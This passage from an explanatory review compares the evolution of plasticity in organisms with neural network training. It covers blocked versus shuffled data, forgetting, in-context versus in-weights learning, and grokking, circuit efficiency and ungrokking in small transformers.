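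If the step size falls to 0.001, fitting and shedding both take 100 times as long. The schedule with 10,000 steps per condition then gives almost exactly the values in the first row, just as smaller mutations restored flexibility in the slow environments. How much of the general rule the model keeps therefore depends on how long each condition lasts relative to the time needed to shed the rule. At the original step size in this example, the model keeps most of the rule as long as each condition lasts much less than 2,000 steps.

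The penalty falls only on b, as in the biological model. Ordinary weight decay would also penalize a, and a long period with a cue of +1 would end near a = b = ½, halfway between the general rule and the fixed answer. The rule is lost completely only if it is penalized more than the fixed answer. In networks, whether this happens depends on the data. A network can lose a general algorithm it has already learned when its training set shrinks, which researchers call ungrokking.

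Flaws in a system's components, like a penalty, can push it away from the general rule. Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and embracing imperfection in physical learning networks*, built an electronic circuit with two self-adjusting resistors and trained it on two tasks in alternation. The settings that solve each task form a line, and the two lines cross at a point that solves both. After each change of task, the circuit moved quickly to the line for the new task, then drifted slowly along it because of small flaws in the components. It stayed near the crossing point when each task was brief but drifted far away when each lasted longer. According to Dillavou and colleagues, a perfect circuit would stay at the crossing point however long each task lasted.

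### Can conditions change too fast?

In the two-number example, faster switching is never worse. If the cue changes at every step, training approximately minimizes the average of the two losses, which is lowest at a = 0 and b = 1/(1 + λ), or about 0.99. But this depends on a smooth path to the general rule.

In *Tuning environmental timescales to evolve and maintain generalists*, Sachdeva, Husain and colleagues (2019) simulated antibodies evolving against two versions of a virus. A specialist binds one version, and a much rarer generalist binds both. Generalists evolved most reliably when the versions alternated at an intermediate speed. Very fast alternation usually killed the population before a generalist appeared, and very slow alternation gave generalists time to mutate back into specialists. A schedule that started slowly and cut each period to five-sixths of the one before worked even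 better. The slow start gave generalists time to appear, and the faster changes later kept them from being lost.

A second version of the model is more relevant to gradient descent, which has no equivalent of extinction. In this version, genotypes with low fitness separated the specialists from the generalists. Fast alternation had the same effect as selecting for average fitness across the two viruses, and populations got stuck near where they started. Slower alternation moved populations from one specialist to another until some found a generalist by chance. In a simulation based on antibodies from an HIV patient, alternating the two versions of the virus produced generalists, while presenting both at once did not.

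Training can also get stuck, so a model may not find a general algorithm even when conditions switch very fast. The ratio in the two-number example predicts whether a general rule will survive once the model has found it, but finding it can require something other than fast switching.

### How closely does gradient descent resemble selection?

Under some simplifying assumptions, natural selection moves in the same average direction as gradient descent. Suppose a genome is a list of continuous numbers and its fitness is a fixed, smooth function of them. One mutant at a time competes with its parent, and mutations are very small and equally likely in every direction. A mutation of length m, at an angle θ to the direction in which fitness rises fastest, changes fitness by

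m × (steepness of the fitness function) × cos θ.

If fitter mutants are more likely to win, mutations that point uphill succeed more often than downhill ones. The sideways parts of the mutations cancel on average because a mutation to the left is as likely as one to the right. The average successful step therefore points straight uphill, which is the direction gradient descent follows if the loss is negative fitness. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, also connect evolution and gradient descent through an equivalence that holds in a limiting case.

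The argument covers the average direction of the steps but not their size or randomness. In gradient descent, the randomness comes from which examples land in each batch, and one unusual example can move many related weights together, whereas random mutations are not coordinated in this way. The argument also leaves out most of the complications of real populations, such as fitness that depends on what other organisms do.

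The single-genotype runs of Rago and colleagues come close to meeting the conditions. They have one mutant at a time, two continuous numbers, small mutations with no preferred direction, and a fitness function that stays fixed until the environment changes. One condition fails because performance depends on the absolute distance from the target, which gives the fitness function a sharp crease exactly where the trait fits. The population sheds its flexibility along that crease, so the argument applies well to the fitting phase but doesn't strictly cover the shedding phase. The two-number example avoids this problem by using squared error, and it shows the same two phases.

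The method of selection also matters. Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, compared several gradient-based methods with two evolutionary ones by training networks to control simulated robots and solve puzzles while the task changed 19 times. Evolution strategies, which test many slightly altered copies of a network and move toward the average of the better ones, had the best balance between learning new tasks and remembering old ones in eight of 18 settings. No gradient-based method did so in any setting.

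Nisioti and colleagues attribute this to the solutions each method finds. Evolution strategies found solutions that still worked after larger random changes to the weights and were more likely to lie in a region that also solved the next task. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the best individuals instead of averaging, learned new tasks better but forgot more. So even if two methods move in the same direction on average, they can differ in how long they keep a solution that works in several conditions.

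### Shuffled and blocked training

Engineers usually shuffle their training data so each batch is a random mixture. If they train a network on one kind of data for a long stretch and then on another, it tends to lose what it learned from the first, an effect called *catastrophic forgetting*.

Shuffling works because the order of small steps barely matters. A step on task A followed by one on task B moves the weights by almost the same amount as the two steps in reverse order. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) gives the difference as proportional to η², where η is the learning rate, while the steps themselves are proportional to η. Ten steps on A followed by ten on B act roughly like one step on each task, ten times as large, so the difference is about 100 times as large while the total movement is still small. In tests on small image classifiers, the effect of order on task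 A had a rank correlation of between 0.96 and 1.00 with the amount of forgetting.

*ExpertMuon-Compass* (Vaidya, Vinod and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of ordering the same 4,000 batches of text, in eight languages, when training a language model with 461 million parameters. One version of the model was trained on the batches in shuffled order, and the other on blocks of 100 steps per language, cycling through the languages five times. The average loss on new text was about 4.41 with shuffling and between 5.45 and 5.49 with blocks, depending on the method of updating the weights. The blocked model therefore gave the correct next piece of text only about a third as much probability as the shuffled one, on a geometric average.

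Since both versions used the same text, the difference must come from the order. Blocks of 100 steps did serious damage, even though periods of 100 steps were harmless in the two-number example. In that example, one simple rule fits both conditions, and only a weak penalty works against it. A language model partway through training has no complete rule for all eight languages, so each block can overwrite weights that the others need. A step count that is safe in one system may therefore be harmful in another. The study used relatively little text and measured only loss, so it doesn't show whether the shuffled model had learned more general algorithms or memorized more about each language.

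### Losing a behavior before losing the ability

A network with a high loss after a block of training may still have the ability it needs. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar and then continued training on text that used only some of its rules (half, in the main experiment). The networks soon almost stopped using the removed rules in their own output. But when those rules appeared in the input, the networks could still interpret them and predict what came next. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

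A smaller step size η delays the loss of the underlying ability more than the loss of the behavior. The time until the behavior disappeared was proportional to 1/η, as expected when every update pushes the same way. The time until the ability disappeared was proportional to 1/η², which is typical of random drift. A step size ten times smaller would therefore make the behavior last ten times as long and the ability 100 times as long. Strong weight decay (large λ) made the ability disappear faster, in a time on the order of 1/(ηλ). The two-number example has the same formula apart from a factor of 2.

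Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before its internal representations started to break down, at around 100 steps. If French text returned before that breakdown, the model recovered its French immediately. After that, it relearned French much less well. For blocked training, this suggests that a network's answers can change with every block while it keeps most of what it knows, provided that each kind of data returns soon enough. The evidence in larger models is thinner, since Luo and colleagues saw this separation between output and internal representations in only some of their tests on two code-writing models.

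### When longer blocks help

Blocks are a disadvantage mainly for in-weights learning. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, gave networks 32 examples from two categories, either mixed together or in blocks of one category each. Networks that learned the examples in their weights did worse with blocks, because their accuracy on the first category fell while they trained on the second. Russin and colleagues also trained networks on many such problems until the networks could learn new ones in context. These networks did better with blocks. The researchers attribute this advantage to the practice problems, which were also in blocks, so it isn't a necessary feature of in-context learning.

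A network can also benefit from blocks if some of its parts learn faster than others. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (2024) describes a simple network in which gates control which groups of weights are active. Gradient descent trains both the weights and the gates, but the gates change faster. The weights divided into groups that each handled one task, and the gates learned to switch between them. Longer blocks made the switching faster. Such a network can store several solutions and change only the gates when the task changes, so it doesn't need one setting of the weights that works in every condition.

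## Do neural networks respond to predictability as organisms do?

If Stephens's theory of learning also applies to neural networks, training should produce a network that learns as it goes only when the best behavior varies between lifetimes and the network can quickly discover it from experience. Lange and Sprekeler (2020) tested this in *Learning Not to Learn* with a gambling game simple enough that they could calculate the best strategy in advance.

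### When learning pays for itself

The game has two slot-machine levers, or arms, and a lifetime lasts T pulls. The safe arm always pays 0. The uncertain arm's average payout, μ, is fixed within a lifetime but differs between lifetimes. Lange and Sprekeler drew μ from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σp, so σp measures how much the tasks vary. Each payout from this arm contains random noise with standard deviation σl. The larger σl is, the more pulls an agent needs to estimate μ.

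Suppose an agent pulls the uncertain arm n times, estimates μ, and spends the rest of its life on whichever arm looks better. Its expected total payout is

−n + (T − n) × E[μ × P(μ̂ > 0)],

where μ̂ is the agent's estimate of μ, P(μ̂ > 0) is the probability that the estimate favors the uncertain arm, and E is the average over possible values of μ. The first term is the price of exploring, because the uncertain arm pays −1 on average. The second term is what the agent earns afterward. The optimal number of exploratory pulls, n*, is the n that makes the total largest. When n* is zero, the best strategy is hard-coded, which here means always pulling the safe arm.

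The estimate combines the payouts in this lifetime with the average across lifetimes:

μ̂ = (−1/σp² + n r̄/σl²) / (1/σp² + n/σl²),

where r̄ is the average payout from the n pulls. After a few noisy pulls, μ̂ is still close to −1, so the agent rarely switches to the uncertain arm. The table gives some values calculated from these formulas.

| σp (variety) | σl (noise) | T (lifetime) | n* | Average gain over the safe arm |
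| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1,000 | about 22 | about 25 |

In the first row, the tasks vary so little that the uncertain arm is better in fewer than one lifetime in 2,000, which is the familiar case for fixed behavior. In the third row, the uncertain arm is better in 16% of lifetimes, and an agent that knew μ from the start would gain about 8 points per lifetime on average. But an agent that had to learn μ would lose 10 points on ten exploratory pulls and gain only about 2.5 points later, so exploring isn't worthwhile. With a lifetime ten times as long, the same exploration is well worth it.

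Fixed behavior can therefore be best even when the right action varies a lot and knowing it would be valuable, because learning it would take too much of the agent's life. In the break-even rule, the cue's reliability, q, was given, but here the agent has to spend time improving it.

### Networks that learn not to learn

To see whether gradient descent would find these strategies, Lange and Sprekeler trained LSTMs, an older type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next. The networks had 48 memory units and received their last action, its payout and a clock. Gradient descent adjusted the weights over 30,000 lifetimes. The weights stayed constant within a lifetime, so a network could learn about μ only by tracking payouts in its memory, which is a form of in-context learning.

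The researchers then tested the networks on games in which the uncertain arm always averaged −1, and counted how often the networks pulled it. The amount of exploration closely matched the theory's predictions. Networks explored under some combinations of σp and σl and always chose the safe arm under others. The range of combinations under which they explored grew as lifetimes got longer.

With σp = 1 and σl = 3, the formula puts the border between the two regions at a lifetime of about 367 pulls, where n* jumps from zero to nine. At that lifetime, exploring nine times earns the same on average as never exploring, but exploring three times loses about 1.5 points, because the three pulls give up 3 points and their noisy payouts rarely reveal a good arm. A network that gradually increases its exploration from zero would therefore do worse before it did better.

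Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with different starting weights in conditions close to the border, where exploring was slightly better. The networks split into a group that never tried the uncertain arm and a group that explored by widely varying amounts. Further from the border, all 1,000 networks adopted similar strategies. Near the border, then, two training runs with the same data statistics can produce one network that learns and another that never does, and the average over many runs may not match either kind of network.

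A second experiment replaced the slot machine with a small maze containing three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, the medium one was in one of five places, and the largest was in one of eleven. Agents trained with short lifetimes went straight to the small reward every time. Those trained with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest searched for the large one. Agents did worse when tested with a different lifetime from the one they trained with, so agents trained with short lifetimes kept their strategy even when they had more time to explore.

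### Varying stability and cue reliability

In the slot-machine game, each lifetime was independent of the one before. Ku and colleagues instead separately controlled how long the correct answer stayed the same during training and how well the input revealed it. They trained small transformers on two tasks.

In the first task, the network was given ten points from a wave, A sin(x + φ), and had to predict the wave's height at a new x. To lower cue reliability, the researchers added noise to the ten points. They controlled stability with a number α between 0 and 1. After each update to the weights, the new amplitude and phase were α times the old values plus (1 − α) times a random draw. With α = 1 the wave never changed, and with α = 0 every update used an unrelated wave.

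The second task used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters. Every character had a hidden label, 0 or 1. The input included two labeled images, one of which showed the same character as the image to be labeled, so a network could either copy the label from the input or recall it from its weights. The label in the input was correct with probability ρ, which set the cue reliability. Stability again depended on α, because every character's hidden label flipped with probability (1 − α)/2 at each update.

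To find out which strategy a network used, the researchers gave it inputs in which the examples followed a different rule from the one in force in training. They measured how far its answer was from the answer implied by the examples (E_context) and from the answer implied by training (E_weights), and calculated

preference score = E_weights / (E_context + E_weights).

A score near 1 means the answers follow the input, which indicates in-context learning, and a score near 0 indicates in-weights learning. The score depends only on the relative size of the errors. Errors of 0.1 and 0.3 give the same score as errors of 1 and 3, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the network is accurate.

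The study covered 11 levels of stability and 12 levels of cue reliability for each task, plus nine settings that varied the number of characters. With three runs per setting, that made 819 training runs of 50,000 updates each.

The results broadly match the biological theory. When conditions changed quickly and cues were reliable, the networks used in-context learning. As α approached 1, the score fell steeply in both tasks and the networks moved toward in-weights learning. One of the paper's subheadings gives the opposite direction, but it is inconsistent with the formula, the figures and the surrounding text. For Omniglot, the shift came late, and below α = 0.95 the score depended mainly on cue reliability.

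The time each label lasted helps to explain why stability had to be so high. At α = 0.95, a character kept its label for 40 updates on average. Each update used 128 inputs, so a given character came up for labeling about once every 13 updates, or about three times before its label changed. That left the network little time to store the label and benefit from it. At α = 0.999, a label lasted 2,000 updates and the character came up nearly 160 times. As in the simulations of Rago and colleagues, the result depends on how long conditions last compared with how fast the learner adapts.

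The wave task tests stability less cleanly than the Omniglot task, because a high α makes the waves more alike as well as slower to change. Over time, the updating rule multiplies the spread of amplitudes and phases by √((1 − α)/(1 + α)), which is one-third at α = 0.8 and about 7% at α = 0.99. Some of the shift to in-weights learning could come from this loss of variety, which corresponds to a smaller σp in the slot-machine game. The Omniglot task doesn't have this problem, since the labels 0 and 1 are equally likely at every α below 1.

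### Which strategy comes first?

The networks often ended up with a different strategy from the one they started with. In a completely stable version of the Omniglot task, they first copied labels from the input and later relied more on their weights. Ku and colleagues compare this to genetic assimilation in Waddington's flies. But in the wave task at α = 0.8, in-weights learning came first and in-context learning came later.

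Their explanation, the *relative-cost hypothesis*, is that a network first adopts the strategy that is easier to learn, then moves toward a different one if it works better in the long run. For Omniglot, copying a label from a matching image is easy for a transformer, while storing 1,623 separate labels takes many examples. For waves, a network can quickly store one typical wave in its weights, but inferring a new wave from ten points requires a more complicated procedure.

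Ku and colleagues measured how hard a strategy is to learn by the total loss a network accumulates over training. For example, a network guessing between two labels has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, on each update. If it guesses for 1,000 updates before mastering the task, its total is about 690, and if it guesses for 10,000, about 6,900. To measure each strategy separately, they trained networks in conditions where only that strategy could work. In-context learning had the lower total loss for Omniglot and in-weights learning had the lower total for waves, as the hypothesis requires.

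This agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear, because accumulated loss largely measures how fast a network learns. It's not surprising that the strategy that networks learn faster when only one is available also appears first when both are available.

A better test is to change how hard the labels are to memorize and see whether the order of the strategies changes. Ku and colleagues made memorization easier by cutting the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, with α = 0.999 and labels in the input that were right 95% of the time. Seeing every character at least once takes about 13,000 random draws on average with 1,623 characters, but only about 520 with 100. With 1,623 characters, the networks started with in-context learning and kept it. With 100, they started with in-weights learning, with a score below 0.2, and later switched to in-context learning.

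The later switch to in-context learning is harder to explain. A label lasted 2,000 updates on average, and the labels in the input were wrong 5% of the time. In-weights learning should therefore have the advantage if the network can relearn a changed label within about 100 updates, or 5% of 2,000. But Ku and colleagues gradually shrank the weight updates during training, as is common, so the weights may have changed too slowly late in training to keep up with the labels. If so, the switch would partly reflect the training schedule, and larger updates late in training might have prevented it. Ku and colleagues did not test this.

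### Do networks pay for flexibility?

The networks differed most clearly from what biology predicts when the Omniglot task was completely stable and the labels in the input were always right. They kept a strong preference for in-context learning. Under the break-even rule, both strategies are right every time in these conditions, so even a small penalty for plasticity should favor the fixed one.

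Ku and colleagues suggest that either in-context learning takes networks almost no resources to maintain or in-weights learning is too hard to acquire. Both could be true. Once a network copies the right label every time, its errors almost disappear, so gradient descent does little to store the labels in the weights as well. The wave task supports this reading, because there the networks moved almost entirely to in-weights learning in stable conditions. If in-context learning were demanding to maintain, that should have worked against it in both tasks.

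The ability to use the examples should need little upkeep, because a transformer of a given size does the same amount of computation on an input whether or not its answer depends on them. Ignoring the examples saves no energy, and the training loss wouldn't fall even if it did.

A small penalty could still have gone undetected. Weight decay λ with step size η shrinks unneeded weights over about 1/(ηλ) updates. At the highest step size used, 0.0001, a weight decay of 0.1 would take about 100,000 updates to have much effect, twice the length of the runs. The experiment shows that any such penalty was too weak to matter within 50,000 updates, but longer runs might give a different result.

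*Relocating Nonlinearity* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulation in which computer programs evolved for 100 generations to judge whether the number of ones in a string was odd or even. A separate statistical learner adjusted each program's answers and started afresh every generation, so programs couldn't inherit what it had learned. The programs' unaided accuracy didn't catch up with their accuracy after learning, as it would have if genetic assimilation had occurred, and in 44 cases the gap widened. When learning is always available, there may be little selection for programs that can solve the task without it.

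### What might take the place of metabolic cost

Learning time is one possible counterpart to the upkeep of an organ, but a network needs to learn a strategy only once, while water fleas with predator sensors must maintain them in every generation. Learning time affects which strategy appears first. It can also determine the final strategy if the first one works so well that the network has little left to learn from.

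Limited capacity also matters. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K different Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. A network could estimate the probabilities by counting transitions in the input, which works for any chain, or it could store the K tables in its weights and use the input to work out which one applied. The memorized solution needs less of the sequence to predict familiar chains well.

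Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds. Below the first, networks learned to identify stored chains before they learned to count transitions, so they never reached the general algorithm. Above it, they learned to count first, and the time this took didn't depend on K. The first threshold arises from how quickly networks learn each strategy relative to the other, much as the relative-cost hypothesis would suggest.

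Between the two thresholds, networks that had learned to count transitions later switched to stored chains. The delay before the switch grew roughly in proportion to 1/(K₂ − K)², where K₂ is the second threshold, so halving the distance to K₂ made the general algorithm last about four times as long. Gibson and colleagues hypothesize that above K₂ the general algorithm lasts indefinitely because the network can't reliably store and retrieve the chains. In the scheme of DeWitt, Sih and Wilson, this is a limit on the memorized solution, so a general algorithm can survive even if it has no advantage in cost.

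Weight size is a third candidate, and it may push in the opposite direction from metabolic cost. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* reports that a penalty on squared weights may help in-context learning last longer. One explanation is that storing many answers takes more total weight than a procedure for reading them from the input. The penalty would then fall more heavily on the fixed solution, whereas most biological models penalize the flexible one. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) treats the choice of strategy more broadly, as a trade-off between loss and complexity.

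These substitutes limit how far biology can guide predictions about networks. The break-even rule still predicts the direction of the effects of stability and cue reliability, because those determine how accurate each strategy can be, but its cost term doesn't carry over in the same way. To predict what a network will learn, a researcher needs to know how quickly it can acquire each strategy, whether each one fits within its capacity, and what the training penalties favor.

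### Comparing transformers with people

In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) compared networks directly with people. Each trial showed a ring of seven images alternating with seven digits, and one more image in the center. The right answer was the digit three steps clockwise from the matching image in the ring. Each image also had the same answer every time, so people could either work out the rule or memorize the answers.

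The researchers varied how evenly the images appeared in training. When every image was equally common, people scored 85.7% on new images, which required the rule, and 7.3% when they had to answer from memory. Guessing would score about 10%. When one image made up about 92% of training trials, they scored 17.0% on new images and 97.4% from memory. Transformers showed the same reversal at a similar degree of unevenness. The human results were replicated with new participants.

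Seeing varied examples early in training helped people but not transformers. The type of network also mattered, since LSTMs learned the training trials but failed to use the rule on new images. This is not a fixed limit of the design, because Lange and Sprekeler's LSTMs did learn from their inputs, and Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield note that LSTMs can learn in context under specific conditions. Training data can favor flexibility without producing it if the learner has trouble acquiring the necessary procedure.

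This experiment varied repetition but not how long a rule lasted or how reliable the cues were. The participants also already had brains shaped by evolution and years of experience finding rules. The results show that people and transformers respond similarly to repetition while learning a task, but they can't show that training creates the ability to learn the way evolution did.

### How far the results extend

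Each transformer in Ku and colleagues' experiments had four layers and learned one of two artificial tasks, in a run of about half an hour on a single chip. Both tasks had clear in-context and in-weights solutions. Text, by contrast, contains many kinds of pattern at once. The spelling of a word rarely changes, while the person "she" refers to changes from passage to passage and depends on nearby cues. A language model could learn spellings in its weights and work out who "she" is from context, so we would learn little about the model from a single preference score.

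Model size may also change how easy each strategy is to learn relative to the other. Reducing the number of labels was enough to reverse the order of the strategies, and a much larger model might store 1,623 labels as easily as the small one stored 100. But a larger model might also learn to copy labels faster. Small experiments can't settle which effect would dominate, and theory has been of limited help so far. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) note in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* that most earlier work on how transformers learn applies only to specific tasks.

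Both direct tests also measure whether a network adjusts to its current conditions, not whether it learns a general rule in its weights. For a task that never changes, such as addition modulo 113, stability and cue reliability can't predict whether a network will store a list of sums or learn the angle-adding procedure, but the amount of weight each solution needs might predict it.

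## When does memorizing become more expensive than learning the rule?

Memorizing a longer list of sums takes larger weights, and past some length it takes larger weights than the angle-adding procedure does. This is the best-tested explanation of why networks end up using the procedure, and it came from attempts to explain grokking, the delayed jump in accuracy on unseen cases.

### The discovery of grokking

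Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill in the blanks of tables such as division modulo 97, with each number shown as an unrelated symbol. In their best-known run, they trained the network on half the table. It got almost all of that half right in under 1,000 updates, but improved very little on the other half for 100,000 updates and took close to a million to master it.

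The delay grew quickly as the training data shrank. One table gave the products of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. When the training set covered 25% to 30% of that table, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. Going from 30% to 25% would therefore make generalizing take five to eight times as long. Weight decay helped more than any other change to training that was tested, and with it, generalizing took less than half as much data as with most of the others.

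A year later, Nanda and colleagues found the angle-adding procedure inside a network that had grokked. Take 110 + 5, where the right answer is 2, and k = 14, one of the five values of k that the network uses:

1. The number 110 becomes 14 × 110/113 of a full turn. Without the whole turns, this leaves 71/113. The number 5 becomes 70/113.
2. Together they make 141/113, which is one whole turn and 28/113.
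3. The answer 2 has the angle 14 × 2/113 = 28/113. It matches exactly, so it gets the highest possible score, cos(0) = 1.

The answer 10 has an angle of 27/113 of a turn, after removing a whole turn, and scores 0.998, almost as high as the answer 2. With k = 35, however, the answer 10 is nearly half a turn away from the right angle and scores −0.99, while the answer 2 still scores 1. Adding up the scores for all five values of k gives the answer 2 a clearly higher total than any other answer.

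To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies (one for each k) greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. They could then track the procedure during training by measuring how well the network did with only those frequencies and without them.

For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network only memorized. The general angle-adding algorithm formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. That accuracy jumped only after the algorithm had formed, between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorized solution.

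### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues use the idea of *circuit efficiency* to explain why training would replace a solution that already gets every training case right. A circuit is a mechanism inside a network that turns inputs into *logits*, the raw scores for each answer before the network converts them into probabilities. An efficient circuit produces large logits from little weight.

Efficiency matters because training continues to change the weights after the network gets every training answer right. Larger logits make the network more confident, which lowers the prediction loss, but they usually require larger weights, which raises the weight decay penalty. If two circuits give the same training answers, training can reduce the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one, which produces the same logits with smaller weights, and weakening the other.

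According to Varma and colleagues, three ingredients together are enough to produce grokking:

- The task has both a general and a memorized solution that fit the training data.
- The general solution is more efficient.
- The general solution takes longer to learn.

They tested these ingredients in a simulation with two ready-made lookup tables. Both gave the right answers on the training data, but only one, the general table, was also right on the test cases. Gradient descent adjusted how strongly each table contributed. With all three ingredients, the test loss fell late, as in grokking. When they made the general table less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables were equally quick to learn, the test loss fell immediately.

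The simulation also shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose multiplying all of a circuit's weights by c multiplies its logits by c^κ, and let P be the *weight norm* (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) that a circuit needs for logits of a standard size. If κ is less than 2, the total loss is lowest when

strength of general circuit / strength of memorizing circuit = (P of memorizing circuit / P of general circuit)^(2κ/(2 − κ)).

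The simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent 3. A memorizing circuit that needs twice the norm of the generalizing circuit therefore ends up one-eighth as strong. If κ is 2 or more, the less efficient circuit disappears.

### The critical dataset size

Efficiency favors the general algorithm only if there are enough training examples. Suppose a network has fit D examples and the researchers add one more. If the network learned the general algorithm, it already gets the new example right, so it doesn't need to change and stays just as efficient. If it memorized the first D examples, it will nearly always get the new one wrong and need extra weight to correct the answer.

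The *critical dataset size* is the number of training examples at which the general algorithm and the memorized solution are equally efficient. A solution is more efficient if it needs a smaller sum of squared weights to reach a given level of confidence. To use invented numbers, suppose the general algorithm needs a sum of 300 for any number of training examples, and the memorized solution needs 0.2 per example. The critical dataset size is then 1,500 examples.

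| Training examples | Cost of memorizing | Cost of the general algorithm | Cheaper solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 100 | 300 | Memorizing |
| 1,000 | 200 | 300 | Memorizing |
| 1,500 | 300 | 300 | Equal |
| 3,800 | 760 | 300 | General algorithm |

Weight decay multiplies each cost by α/2, so the penalties are equal when

(α/2) × 0.2 × D = (α/2) × 300.

The factor α/2 cancels, which leaves D = 1,500. Stronger weight decay should therefore speed up the change from one solution to the other without moving the threshold. But it also leads the network to produce smaller logits, so the threshold stays the same only if smaller logits reduce both solutions' weight penalties by the same proportion. Treating the penalty for memorizing as a straight line is also a simplification, since the argument requires only that the penalty rises.

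### Testing the theory

Varma and colleagues first measured how much weight memorizing and general networks need to produce logits of a given size, using transformers trained on addition modulo 113. They made networks that could only memorize by giving the sums random answers. For networks that used almost only the general algorithm, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which the angle-adding procedure produced over 95% of the output. The memorizing networks needed more weight as the dataset grew, but the general ones did not. The amount also varied widely with the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorizing networks needed less weight than the general ones.

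The theory also predicted that a network could lose a general algorithm it had already learned. If a trained network continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorizing them becomes the more efficient solution. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums and then on small subsets. When the subsets were small enough, the networks still got every training sum right, but their accuracy on the rest fell from 100% to nearly zero. The researchers call this *ungrokking*.

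Catastrophic forgetting usually happens when new data overwrites what a network learned from old data. Here the researchers only removed examples, and the rest still fit the rule. As in the biological simulations with slow environmental change, the network lost a general solution because a narrower one had become more efficient. The drop came at almost the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay they tried. They also found ungrokking in other arithmetic and symmetry tasks, and in most of those the threshold did not depend on weight decay either.

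Near the threshold, the theory allowed one circuit to take over completely or the network to keep a mixture and show *semi-grokking*, a late improvement to only middling accuracy. To look for semi-grokking, Varma and colleagues ran 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 sums. At least six clearly ended that way, including one at 83% accuracy on unseen sums. Others stopped improving for a while and then resumed. One network with 1,532 examples stayed near 55% for about 10 million passes before it reached 100%. Six runs in 200 is weak evidence, but the mixtures would be hard to explain if networks could only memorize or follow the rule.

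The threshold is less exact than it looks in the table. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already learned the rule still had about 70% after training on only 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone determined the result, the starting point wouldn't matter. Varma and colleagues describe the critical dataset size as "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns.

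The critical size is also easy to confuse with the smallest dataset on which grokking happens in a reasonable time. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports no grokking on modular addition or subtraction with 25% of the data or less, and treats 25% as the threshold below which generalization is impossible. But its networks trained for only 15,000 to 30,000 passes, while the network with 1,532 examples, 12% of its table, generalized after tens of millions of passes. The training time needed to generalize rises steeply as the dataset shrinks, so a short experiment will overestimate the critical size.

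### Is weight decay necessary?

Weight decay is central to the theory, but Power and colleagues had turned it off in their best-known run. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation. They suspect that gradient descent favors efficient solutions even without weight decay, and that weight decay strengthens this tendency.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) explain grokking differently in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. A network can fit its data by combining the features it computed at the start of training, without learning new ones. During this *lazy* training, the weights barely move and the network behaves like a linear model. In their account, grokking happens when a network first fits the training set this way and only later learns features that suit the task.

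The main example is a target that depends on the square of a weighted sum of D input numbers. A network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples to generalize, but one that learns new features needs only on the order of D. For D = 100, that is roughly 10,000 examples versus 100. Between those numbers, a network with fixed features can fit the training set but fails on new cases, so it has to change its features to generalize. This account therefore also predicts that grokking needs a certain amount of data, for a reason unrelated to the size of the weights.

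Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so training is lazier and the delay is longer. With a small constant, the delay vanished, even in the type of transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Kumar and colleagues also trained a network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and its weight norm rose while it grokked, so a falling weight norm can't be a general requirement for grokking.

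This left open why many networks do need weight decay. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace part of the answer to rounding errors. Networks usually convert logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of answer c = e^(logit of c) / (sum of e^(logit) over all answers).

Once a network gets every training answer right, it can lower its loss by scaling up all its logits, which changes none of its answers. Computers commonly store numbers to about seven significant digits, so if the right answer's logit is about 17 higher than the others, the other answers' terms can be too small to change the softmax sum. The right answer's computed probability is then exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and the example no longer provides a signal to strengthen that answer. If this happens to enough examples before the general algorithm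 has formed, learning stops.

Prieto and colleagues tested this by replacing the softmax with a function that grows more slowly. Networks that had previously done no better than guessing now grokked without weight decay, and their weight norms rose substantially. In another experiment, they removed the part of each update that only rescaled the existing weights. This nearly eliminated the delay, and one network reached 100% accuracy on unseen cases within 400 updates. They conclude that weight decay helps mainly by preventing this useless scaling.

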